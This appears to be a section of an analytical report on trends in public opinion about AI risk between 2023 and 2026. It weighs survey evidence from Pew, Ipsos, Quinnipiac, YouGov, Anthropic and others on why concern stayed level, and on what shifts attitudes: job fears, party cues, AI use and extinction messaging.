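One survey can't show whether anyone's worry deepened, however. Anthropic's main figures also count everyone who gave at least the second-lowest rating as worried. By that count, 64% worried about lost jobs, but the figure doesn't distinguish mild unease from terror. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey, so it could later compare the highest ratings with those from 2025.

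Gallup's question about harm gives a rough idea of what such a comparison might find. Saying that AI does more harm than good is probably a stronger statement than saying that one is more concerned than excited about it, and fewer people say it. The share who say it dipped after 2023 but was back to about the same level in 2026, so it shows no sign that worry deepened over the whole period.

Even if worry deepened among people who were already concerned, that would leave much of the level trend unexplained. In August 2023, 46% of Americans were either mainly excited about AI or equally concerned and excited. Pew's question could detect a shift among them to being mainly concerned, but after three years of rapid progress there was no net movement in that direction.

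### Advances that most people don't see

METR's tasks have little to do with most people's lives. Someone who uses AI for recipes or polite emails may not notice the difference between a model that can do an hour's programming and one that can do a day's, and so would have no reason to worry about the advance.

Ipsos has asked whether AI products have profoundly changed people's daily lives in the past three to five years, and whether they will do so in the next three to five. The results up to 2025 are from Stanford HAI and those for 2026 from Ipsos:

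| Survey | Have changed my life | Will change my life |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 49% | 60% |
| 2023 | 49% | 66% |
| 2024 | 50% | 66% |
| 2025 | 53% | 67% |
| 2026 | 54% | 66% |

The share of people who had noticed a change in their lives rose by only 5 points in more than four years, and some of that rise could be due to changes in which countries were surveyed. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a similar contrast in the United States. In May 2026, 65% of adults had used a chatbot or another language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, but only 18% felt that AI already heavily influenced their daily routine.

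People can know what AI is able to do without feeling that it has changed their lives. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that put mostly the same questions to American adults and to the staff of Anthropic, who build advanced models and use them every day. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that in August 2026, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees judged when AI could do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-worthy discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

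This is the best evidence against the idea that the public has missed the advances, but it leaves out two groups. The adults came from an opt-in online panel, which excluded people who don't use the internet. The researchers also left out "don't know" answers, which made up between 12% and 21% of responses, depending on the question. People who hadn't noticed what AI can do were probably more likely than others to be in one of these groups.

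People may also agree that AI can do a task but disagree about how well it does it. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI's help, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Some of this gap must come from differences in their work, since AI speeds up programming more than many other jobs.

Many people also rated AI highly in Anthropic's larger survey of late 2025, where respondents judged how well AI could do 14 workplace tasks. For research, 75% thought it was at least as good as a person. The lowest figure was 44%, for service and support.

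It is also doubtful that people would worry more if they saw more of what AI can do. In the same survey, 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it. People were also more willing to have AI involved in tasks they thought it did well. The comparison between users and non-users is weak evidence about the effect of using AI, though, because people who like AI are more likely to start using it.

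The heaviest users are also too few to affect the total much. In late 2025, about 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and in their personal lives. Even if the share of this group who were mainly concerned changed by 20 points, the national figure would move by

0.06 × 20 = 1.2 points

which is within the margin of error. Heavy users may therefore have reacted strongly to the advances without any visible effect on Pew's results. For everyone else, the evidence suggests that people have a fair idea of what AI can do today, even if few of them feel it in their daily lives.

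### Advances that people already expected

Perhaps people concluded in 2023 that AI would soon be very powerful, and became worried then. Later models would only have confirmed what they believed.

The timing in Ipsos's results fits this explanation well. The share of people who expected AI to profoundly change their lives rose from 60% to 66% between December 2021 and mid-2023, when nervousness also jumped. Both have been nearly flat since. If people were reacting to what they expected, that would also help explain why concern jumped before most of them had noticed any change in their lives.

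However, the public expects less of AI than people close to the technology do. Sacher and colleagues report that 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic's staff. The 39% excludes adults who answered "don't know". Among all adults, the share was between 31% and 34%. On average, working Americans expected AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75%. About 5% of American workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job, compared with over half of the staff.

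Anthropic's staff may be too optimistic, and they have a stake in the company's success. But a comparison with outside experts had a similar result. According to Stanford HAI, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, collected predictions from AI experts and the public. On questions about AI's capabilities, the two groups' predictions matched in only 9% of cases. When they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

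The public expected less progress than experts did, but it may not have underestimated what happened. To test that, researchers would need the public's forecasts from 2023 of what AI could do by 2026. They could also check whether people revise their forecasts as AI improves, since people who foresaw the advances would have little to revise.

The evidence is mixed on whether people's expectations of AI's effects are rising. 박정환 reports that the pollster Morning Consult repeated the Anthropic questions with 7,613 adults in late September 2026. The share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month, a large change for samples of this size. Pew found that Americans' expectations of job losses had also grown since 2024. But in Ipsos's global surveys, 11% of people said AI was "very likely" to replace them in their own job within five years and 56% said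 "not likely", the same shares in 2024 and 2025.

The Anthropic study also suggests a better version of the second premise, which is that worry may depend less on what AI can do now than on what people think it will do next. Among both Americans and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason similarly about what capable AI would do to jobs, but they differ in how capable they expect it to become.

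If so, it is less puzzling that concern has stayed level. People can see that a new model is better than the last one without concluding that the next few will be better still. They update their view of current AI but hardly change what they expect of it by 2030, so their level of concern hardly changes either.

This is only a hypothesis. A link between two expectations doesn't show that one causes the other, and expecting higher unemployment isn't the same as being more concerned than excited about AI. Higher expectations can also bring more hope. The researchers used an economic model to work out the US economic growth in 2030 implied by each person's answers. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Someone who came to share the staff's expectations would have more reason to worry about their job, but also to look forward to being richer.

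### General attitudes that anchor the answer

Existing attitudes, which Ipsos uses to explain differences between countries, could also keep opinion of AI steady over time. If people's views of AI depend on their views of the economy, politics and society, which change slowly, their views of AI will change slowly too, however fast the technology improves.

A simple way to express the idea is

answer = w × general outlook + (1 − w) × view of AI itself

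where w is the weight of the general outlook. Suppose w is 0.9, and people's view of AI itself becomes half a standard deviation more negative. Their answers would shift by 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05 standard deviations. By the earlier calculation, that is about 2 points on Pew's question, too small to stand out from chance. Strong anchoring could therefore hide a considerable change in what people think of the technology.

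But the jump in 2023 is hard to reconcile with an anchor this strong. For answers to shift by 0.36 standard deviations, people's view of AI itself would have had to change by ten times as much, or 3.6 standard deviations, which isn't credible. Their general outlook can't have changed enough in eight months to make up the difference either. More plausibly, ChatGPT led people to form a first real opinion of AI, which they fitted to what they already thought of technology companies and the government, and have mostly kept. Ipsos gives a similar account, describing ChatGPT's arrival as an earthquake followed by little movement.

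Some of Anthropic's results fit this version. Only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution on the list, and only 20% trusted the federal government. Someone who distrusts everyone in charge of AI may not find a better model much more worrying than the one before. People who used AI daily for both work and personal purposes trusted every institution more than other people did and worried less about every harm. A generally trusting outlook could explain both, but these users were also disproportionately young, male and college-educated.

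Trust in government may also help explain the opposite trends among Democrats and Republicans. A Republican president took office in January 2025, which gave Republicans more reason to trust the government that oversees AI and Democrats less. But concern was already rising among Democrats before then, so the change of president can't be the whole reason.

General optimism or pessimism doesn't determine every answer people give about AI. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first results of a monthly index, based on an online survey of more than 7,300 American adults in October. Positive answers led by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by about 30 points on whether it would create more jobs. If people were only expressing their mood about the economy, these two results should be much closer.

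The main weakness of the anchoring explanation is that it can be made to fit almost any result. If concern changes instead of staying level, one can always say that something broke the anchor. A fair test would follow the same people for several years and repeatedly measure their trust in institutions, economic outlook and view of AI. If the anchoring explanation is right, people who lose trust in institutions should become more concerned about AI soon afterwards, even if nothing about AI has changed for them.

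### A change in salience

Salience, which is how important people find an issue compared with other issues, can change while concern stays the same. Someone whose worry about AI hasn't changed since 2023 might have considered it far less important than the cost of living then, but almost as important now.

Pollsters usually measure salience in one of two ways. They can ask people to name the most important problem facing the country without offering a list, so an issue counts only if it comes to mind. Or they can show people a list and ask them to pick their main concerns, which produces higher figures because the list reminds them of issues.

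The broadest recent figure comes from the 15-country Public First poll mentioned earlier, which had people choose their top concerns from a list. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of the more than 18,000 respondents put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or rivalries between major powers. Many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control", and fears about jobs and criminals misusing AI were also common.

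Whether a third is a large share depends on how many issues were on the list and how many each person could pick. If people picked five of 15 issues at random, for instance, about a third would pick each issue. AI's lead over immigration is more informative because both issues were on the same list.

AI would probably rank lower if people were asked about the most important issue today, because more people in Ipsos's 2026 survey expected AI to affect their lives in the coming years than felt it already had.

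The Argument's poll of American voters suggests this too: only 6% put AI among their top two issues, in the same month that Pew found 52% of Americans mainly concerned. Even if everyone who put AI in their top two was also mainly concerned about it, they made up only about one in nine of the concerned:

6 / 52 = 12%

AI could therefore become several times more salient without any change in the 52%. That would matter because politicians have more reason to act on a worry that affects how people vote than on one people mention only when a pollster asks.

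Evidence that salience has risen since 2023 is lacking. There seems to be no published series covering 2023 to 2026 that counts AI separately in answers to the "most important problem" question. The Public First and Argument polls each give a single figure, and their questions differ too much for a comparison to show a trend.

The closest thing to a repeated ranking is the British series on the likely causes of human extinction, in which the share who picked AI more than doubled between February 2022 and 2023. But concern also jumped in other surveys at about that time, and the series ends just as the flat period begins. More recently, AI overtook climate change as experts' top concern in the 2026 edition of an annual risk survey by the insurance company AXA, according to Ipsos. This is weak evidence about voters, because experts on risk may have reacted to advances that the public ignored.

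Even a clear rise in AI's ranking would not necessarily mean that people had become more worried about AI. Rankings are relative, so AI can move up when people stop worrying about inflation.

A rise in AI's salience also wouldn't fully explain why concern stayed level. It would show that the advances had some effect on the public, but not why they made AI more important to people without making it more worrying. One possible reason is that people think of the same worry more often when AI is constantly in the news and at work. Researchers could check this by asking people how often they think about AI as well as how they feel about it.

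### How well the explanations hold up

The evidence is clearest against the idea that most people haven't noticed what AI can do. The public and Anthropic's staff gave similar answers about its present abilities, and the heaviest users of AI worry less about it. The timing of Ipsos's results gives somewhat more support to the idea that people foresaw the advances, but the public's forecasts are low and have recently changed. It seems more likely that people notice each advance but still expect only moderate progress in the coming years.

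Anchoring is a plausible reason that opinions stayed the same once people had formed them in 2023. Low expectations may add to this effect, since people who don't think AI will transform their lives soon have little reason to rethink a settled view. But nobody has shown that changes in trust or economic outlook come before changes in concern about AI.

No one has tested whether people who were already concerned have become more worried, or whether AI has become a more important issue to the public. The level trend would be most misleading if either were true, because the public would have reacted to AI's progress in ways that Pew's question doesn't measure. Pollsters could test both cheaply by asking people who are mainly concerned how strong their concern is, and by asking everyone to name the country's most important problem before any question mentions AI. The answers wouldn't show what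 changed between 2023 and 2026 unless an earlier survey had asked the same questions.

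## What shifts public attitudes to AI risk

Settled attitudes may keep people's views of AI stable, but those views shifted in 2023. Later, young adults and Democrats became more worried while other Americans became less worried. Possible causes of these shifts include dramatic events, fear for jobs, signals from political parties, news coverage, people's own use of AI, and deliberate campaigns.

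The evidence for these causes varies in strength. It is weakest when opinion simply changes soon after an event, because many other things happen in the same months. A panel study can show, for example, whether the people who started using AI are the ones who became less worried, although something else may have caused both. Experiments provide the strongest evidence because researchers decide at random who sees a message, but most experiments cover only a few minutes of someone's life.

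| Proposed cause | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release | Worry jumped in the US and in 24 countries | Coincidence in time |
| Warnings of September 2026 | Some polls report growing worry, another shows no change | Coincidence in time |
| Fear for jobs | Job pessimism and concern both rose most among young adults | Coincidence in time |
| Party cues | Democrats became more concerned than Republicans after 2023 | Coincidence in time |
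| Personal use | Finnish studies that followed the same people | Panel data |
| Headlines and messages | Researchers chose at random which headlines people read | Experiment |

### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the jump in 2023, but a lot else happened between the surveys:

| Date | Event or survey |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
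| 12–18 December 2022 | Pew finds 38% of Americans more concerned than excited |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause in training more powerful systems |
| 30 May 2023 | Leading scientists and executives sign a statement on extinction |
| 9 June 2023 | Ipsos completes the survey that shows nervousness up in 24 countries |
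| 31 July–6 August 2023 | Pew finds 52% more concerned than excited |

The best argument that ChatGPT caused the rise in worry is how widespread the rise was. Worry rose in every country that Ipsos compared, and in the United States it rose in every age group and in both parties. A national scandal or a party's campaign would not have raised worry so widely, whereas people all over the world heard about ChatGPT.

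Britons also became more worried about AI without becoming more pessimistic in general. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that British support for government planning against threats from AI rose by 20 points in about a year, while Britons became no more likely to expect human extinction in their lifetime.

Concern had barely moved two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and by mid-2023 people were no more likely than before to feel that AI had changed their daily lives. Many people's worry probably came from news and conversation rather than from using the chatbot, which makes it hard to separate ChatGPT's effect from those of GPT-4 and the two public letters.

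In the March letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the May statement, the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The May statement can explain little of the rise in nervousness, because it appeared only ten days before Ipsos finished interviewing. Any effect it had on American worry about extinction did not last, since that worry was no higher in YouGov's November survey than in April. The March letter is harder to rule out as a cause, because it came before YouGov's first American survey on the subject and before both surveys that recorded the rise.

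A later burst of publicity had no visible effect on whether Britons thought first of human survival when AI came up. In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety, and newspapers again filled with warnings about humanity's future. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that 18% of Britons thought of this risk first, compared with 17% earlier that year. Perhaps warnings change fewer minds once people have already heard the idea. Or the question may not detect increased worry, because someone can become more worried about extinction and still think of jobs first.

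The letters were also partly a consequence of ChatGPT, since calls to slow down AI would have attracted far less attention if millions of people had not just seen a chatbot write essays. It is therefore reasonable to say that ChatGPT's release set off the change, if that includes the competition and warnings that followed. How much worry the chatbot would have caused without them is unknown, and no country was isolated enough from the news to serve as a comparison.

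### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and other warnings drew wide attention. Several pollsters surveyed Americans that month, but only some repeated questions from their earlier polls.

Quinnipiac University Poll had the most useful earlier results. It asks whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good "when it comes to your day-to-day life". The September figures come from its later poll:

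| Survey | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The March survey of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points, including the effect of weighting. If the September survey had about the same margin, the margin for the change is 4.7 points, so the true change could be between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. That rules out a large rise in the share of Americans who expected AI to harm their daily lives. This share had clearly risen, by 11 points, between April 2025 and March 2026, months before the warnings. Answers to a similar Gallup question also became more negative between 2025 and 2026. In Quinnipiac's figures, about 7 of the 11 points match a fall in the share of people without an opinion, and 4 match a fall in positive answers.

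The September warnings may still have had an effect, because they were about AI systems escaping control and killing people, while the question is about the respondent's own daily life. Someone newly afraid that AI will eventually end humanity may still expect it to help with their work for now. The question about human survival, on which 73% were concerned, is much closer to the warnings, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for comparison.

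YouGov's articles describe growing worry in both the United States and Britain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a survey from 18 to 21 September. This question was about risks in general, so the warnings could well have affected the answers without affecting Quinnipiac's results.

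The timing is less clear in Britain. YouGov reported growing worry among Britons about AI's impact in the same week as a series of warnings. Identifying that trend required earlier surveys, so part of the increase may have happened before that week. British enthusiasm for AI products had already dropped sharply in Ipsos's 2026 survey. Ipsos (2026) also announced in September that anxiety about technology in general had reached a record level in Britain. If people were growing more anxious about all technology, worry about AI would probably have risen even without the warnings.

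A much higher figure came from a CNN poll that month. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports that three-quarters of Americans felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about the rapid growth of AI. It is tempting to set this beside the 52% who were more concerned than excited in Pew's June survey and conclude that worry had soared. But Pew also had 37% in its middle option. If CNN's question pushed people to choose a side, it would have reached 75% without any change in opinion as long as this share of Pew's middle group leaned towards concern:

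(75 − 52) / 37 = 62%

That is quite believable. The words "rapid growth" may have raised the figure as well.

Pew's October survey is better evidence of change because it repeated earlier questions. But it showed growing pessimism about AI's effects on the environment and schools, which have little to do with AI escaping human control. Either the warnings made people more negative about AI in general, or the shift had other causes.

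The warnings most likely increased worry about AI as a danger to society but hardly affected what people expected in their own lives. The evidence for this is thin. A better test would compare people who answered a survey just before the news broke with people who answered the same survey just after. Even with 500 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so only a large effect would be detectable.

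### Fear for jobs

Unlike overall concern, the expectation that AI will destroy jobs has risen in all three of the main American surveys that ask about it:

| Pollster | Answer counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park (Pew) | Fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (2026) |
| Gallup | Fewer jobs over the next 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | Fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

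In Pew's surveys, the share who expected more jobs was 5% both times, while the share who thought AI wouldn't make much difference fell from 14% to 10%. In Quinnipiac's, the share who expected more job opportunities fell from 13% to 7%.

Pew's 37-country survey, which Lippert describes, found that more people expected job losses than job gains in almost every country. But results for one year can't show whether job fears are growing worldwide.

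Job fears look like a good explanation for the growing concern among young Americans. Pew's figures for 2024 and 2026 allow a comparison by age, in percentage points:

| Age | Change in expecting fewer jobs | Change in being more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |

The age groups are in the same order in both columns, but there are only four groups, and job fears alone don't explain the sizes of the changes well. If they did, concern would have risen a little among people aged 50 to 64, but it fell by 9 points.

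Nor is the rise in job pessimism large enough to account for the change among young adults. Suppose that 50% of young adults who expected fewer jobs were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 20% of the others. These invented shares roughly reproduce the actual level of concern in 2024. Moving 12% of young adults from the second group to the first would then raise concern by

0.12 × (50 − 20) = 3.6 points

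Even if every new pessimist had gone from unconcerned to concerned, they would account for only 12 points of the 16-point rise in concern.

This calculation counts only whether people expect job losses. A student who already expected losses in 2024 may now expect them before she graduates, which would worry her more without changing her answer. The calculation could therefore understate how much job fears matter.

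In Quinnipiac's March survey, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest adults, expected fewer job opportunities, more than in any older generation. Yet only 26% of those with a job were concerned that AI might make it obsolete, slightly below the average of 30% for all workers. That average was 21% a year earlier. The question leaves out people still looking for their first job, who may have the most to fear.

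The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) describes another survey, which included people without jobs. It was a probability-based online survey with two rounds, in February–March and June–July 2026. In the first round, 29% of adults under 30 were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. But overall concern had risen much less since 2024 in the older group than in the younger one.

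Young adults differ from older people more on the environment and education than on jobs. In the second round, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the environment, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over, a gap of 32 points. The gap was 22 points on education and 19 on jobs. These figures are rough because the sample included only 213 people under 30. Still, together with Pew's October results on schools and the environment, they make it likely that jobs are only one of several sources of young people's growing concern.

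### Party cues and the news

Few people have time to study AI policy, so many may rely on what political scientists call party cues, the positions taken by politicians they already trust. If Democratic leaders stress the dangers of AI and Republican leaders stress competition with China, their supporters' views will move apart, even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

Party cues would fit the change since 2023, in which Democrats became more concerned and Republicans less. The size of the gap in 2026 depends on the question:

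| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 88% | 59% | 29 |
| AI's risks very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac, March) | 59% | 52% | 7 |

The partisan gap is widest on what the government should do and narrowest on people's own lives. This is consistent with people taking their opinions from their party, since politicians talk about regulation and people can judge their daily lives for themselves. But answers about regulation also partly reflect trust in the current government, regardless of what people think of AI.

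Voters don't clearly associate AI with one party. According to Fox News (2026), 51% of registered voters said in April that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. In AP-NORC's poll, reported by Fortune, Americans had little confidence in either party on AI, and people in both parties were worried about jobs. However, 84% of Republicans in the Fox poll chose their own party. Party loyalty evidently affects some answers about AI, even if it doesn't explain how worried people are.

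The best evidence that opinion can move without following party lines comes from the Annenberg survey, which interviewed 1,241 people in both rounds. Between late winter and summer of 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. It grew by 12 points among Democrats and by 15 among Republicans, although President Trump had ordered faster permits for data centres in 2025.

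Among the people interviewed both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points, with a 95% range from 9 to 16. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. People can turn against something AI needs because it affects them directly, without changing their view of AI. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre about three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

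Frequent news stories about AI make it come to mind more easily, which would raise its salience. Stories about a particular danger give people something definite to picture, which can make them sound more worried, as YouGov's extinction questions suggest. News could also widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans, who tend to follow different outlets and may hear different accounts of the same event.

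Timing is the only evidence so far that links coverage to the party pattern. To test the link, researchers would have to record which outlets each person follows, count those outlets' stories about AI, and check whether people became more worried after their own outlets increased coverage. Without that evidence, worry could be driving coverage instead, since editors publish more about a subject when readers are anxious about it.

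Party cues are easier to test. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample that leaders of their party want strict limits on AI, tell the other half nothing, and compare the answers. This would show whether cues can move opinion on AI. Showing that they caused the change after 2023 would also require evidence of what party leaders were saying at the time and who heard them.

### Using AI

People who use AI a lot are more positive about it. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may have reassured the heavy users, or people who distrusted AI from the start may have avoided it.

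National trends don't show whether using AI makes people less worried about it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who said they had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. Expectations of harm in daily life grew over the same months, but this doesn't rule out a reassuring effect, because too few people started using AI for one to show. Even if becoming a user made someone 20 percentage points less likely to expect harm, the national figure would have fallen by only about 1 point, and other influences could easily have outweighed that.

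People who say they know more about AI also tend to use it more, and they are more worried about it by some measures but less by others. In the March survey, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the more knowledgeable group was slightly less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life (54% against 61%). People who follow AI closely may be comfortable with the tools they use but alarmed about where the technology is going.

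Studies that follow the same people over time can give better evidence of what changes attitudes. In the Finnish panels, people who felt more in control of technology or more connected through it became less negative about AI, which suggests that good experiences can reduce negative feelings. But the panels measured how people felt about technology, not how much they used AI. Feeling more positive about AI could also have made people feel more in control.

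Using AI more doesn't necessarily make people more enthusiastic about it. In the small study *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, both positive and negative attitudes weakened over time as people felt more dependent on AI. If this pattern is common, regular users may come to find AI ordinary.

Researchers could use the Annenberg data to check whether people who used AI more in summer than in winter had become more optimistic about it, because both AI use and opinions of AI changed over those four months. The correlation between people's answers in the two rounds was 0.66 for how often they used AI and 0.64 for its expected effect on the country.

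The published averages can't show whether using AI changes people's attitudes, because people move between the groups. The gap between heavy users and non-users in the share expecting a negative effect grew from 12 points to 25, and the number of non-users also grew. Some wary people may have stopped using AI and joined the non-users, or people who kept using it may have become more positive. With only about 200 to 250 non-users in each round, chance could also explain much of the change.

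An experiment would be more convincing than any of these comparisons. Researchers could recruit people who don't use AI, give a random half of them free access to an AI tool and some training, then ask everyone about their worries several months later. Everyone in the study would have to be willing to try AI, so the result might not apply to people who refuse to use it.

### Messages about extinction

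Experiments with headlines provide the clearest evidence that media messages can change what people worry about. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract the public from the harm AI does today. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm to society, or as beneficial.

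The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as biased decisions. These immediate harms worried them much more than extinction did. Becoming more concerned about one AI risk doesn't seem to make people less concerned about others.

The effect might be smaller in everyday life, where many people would scroll past such a headline or soon see one with the opposite message. Making people more concerned also doesn't necessarily win their support. Of the campaign messages tested in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, those about extinction did worst.

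*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a study at Harvard University, tested a much longer message on a much less typical audience. It surveyed people at a March 2026 public event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then discussed the argument with him for 35 minutes, raising objections, before the audience asked questions.

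People answered the same questions before and after. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used each range's midpoint to calculate averages. Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range.

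People who had heard little about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | −4 points |

If random errors were the only reason people changed their answers, rises and falls would have been about equally common. A split of 29 to 6 is very unlikely to be chance, so something about the evening raised the answers.

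But the results show little about how the public would react. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and before it began they already put the risk at about 50%. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded development, the average answer was 16%. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The matched group was also only about half of the roughly 180 attendees, and those who left early or ignored the second survey may have found the talk less persuasive.

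The study also had no control group. After an hour with a speaker who is sure of his case, some people may give a higher number because they feel it is expected, even in an anonymous poll. Others may raise their estimate just because they have spent an hour thinking about the subject. To measure the effect of the arguments themselves, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some of the audience to a different discussion of AI, then ask everyone the same questions.

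Even a real effect of this size might not show in national polls. If a message reached a fifth of all adults and made another 6% of them mainly concerned about AI, the national figure would rise by

0.20 × 6 = 1.2 points

Pew's question couldn't distinguish that from chance. National poll results can therefore stay flat even if messages work quite well on the people who hear them.

### How long the effects last

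The Harvard audience answered the second survey at the end of the event and was not surveyed again, so the study provides no evidence of how long the 6.4-point rise lasted. If the effect halved every month, the rise would shrink to 0.8 points after three months. If it didn't fade, repeated events could gradually change opinion among the people they reach.

National surveys suggest that some worries about AI fade faster than others. After the jump in 2023, Americans' worry about extinction fell for a time, while their concern about AI in daily life stayed close to its new level. General unease may last because people keep encountering AI at work and in the media, while fear of extinction may need fresh news. This comparison is only suggestive, because different pollsters measured the two kinds of worry and nobody knows how much of the worry about extinction in April 2023 came from the warnings.

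How long the worry of September 2026 lasts will depend partly on whether the warnings continue. Repeating the September poll questions during a quiet period could show whether national worry has fallen. Measuring how long the effect of a particular message lasts would require an experiment that interviews the same people again after a week, a month and a year. The experiment would also need to interview a control group that never saw the message at the same times, because news during that year could change everyone's answers.
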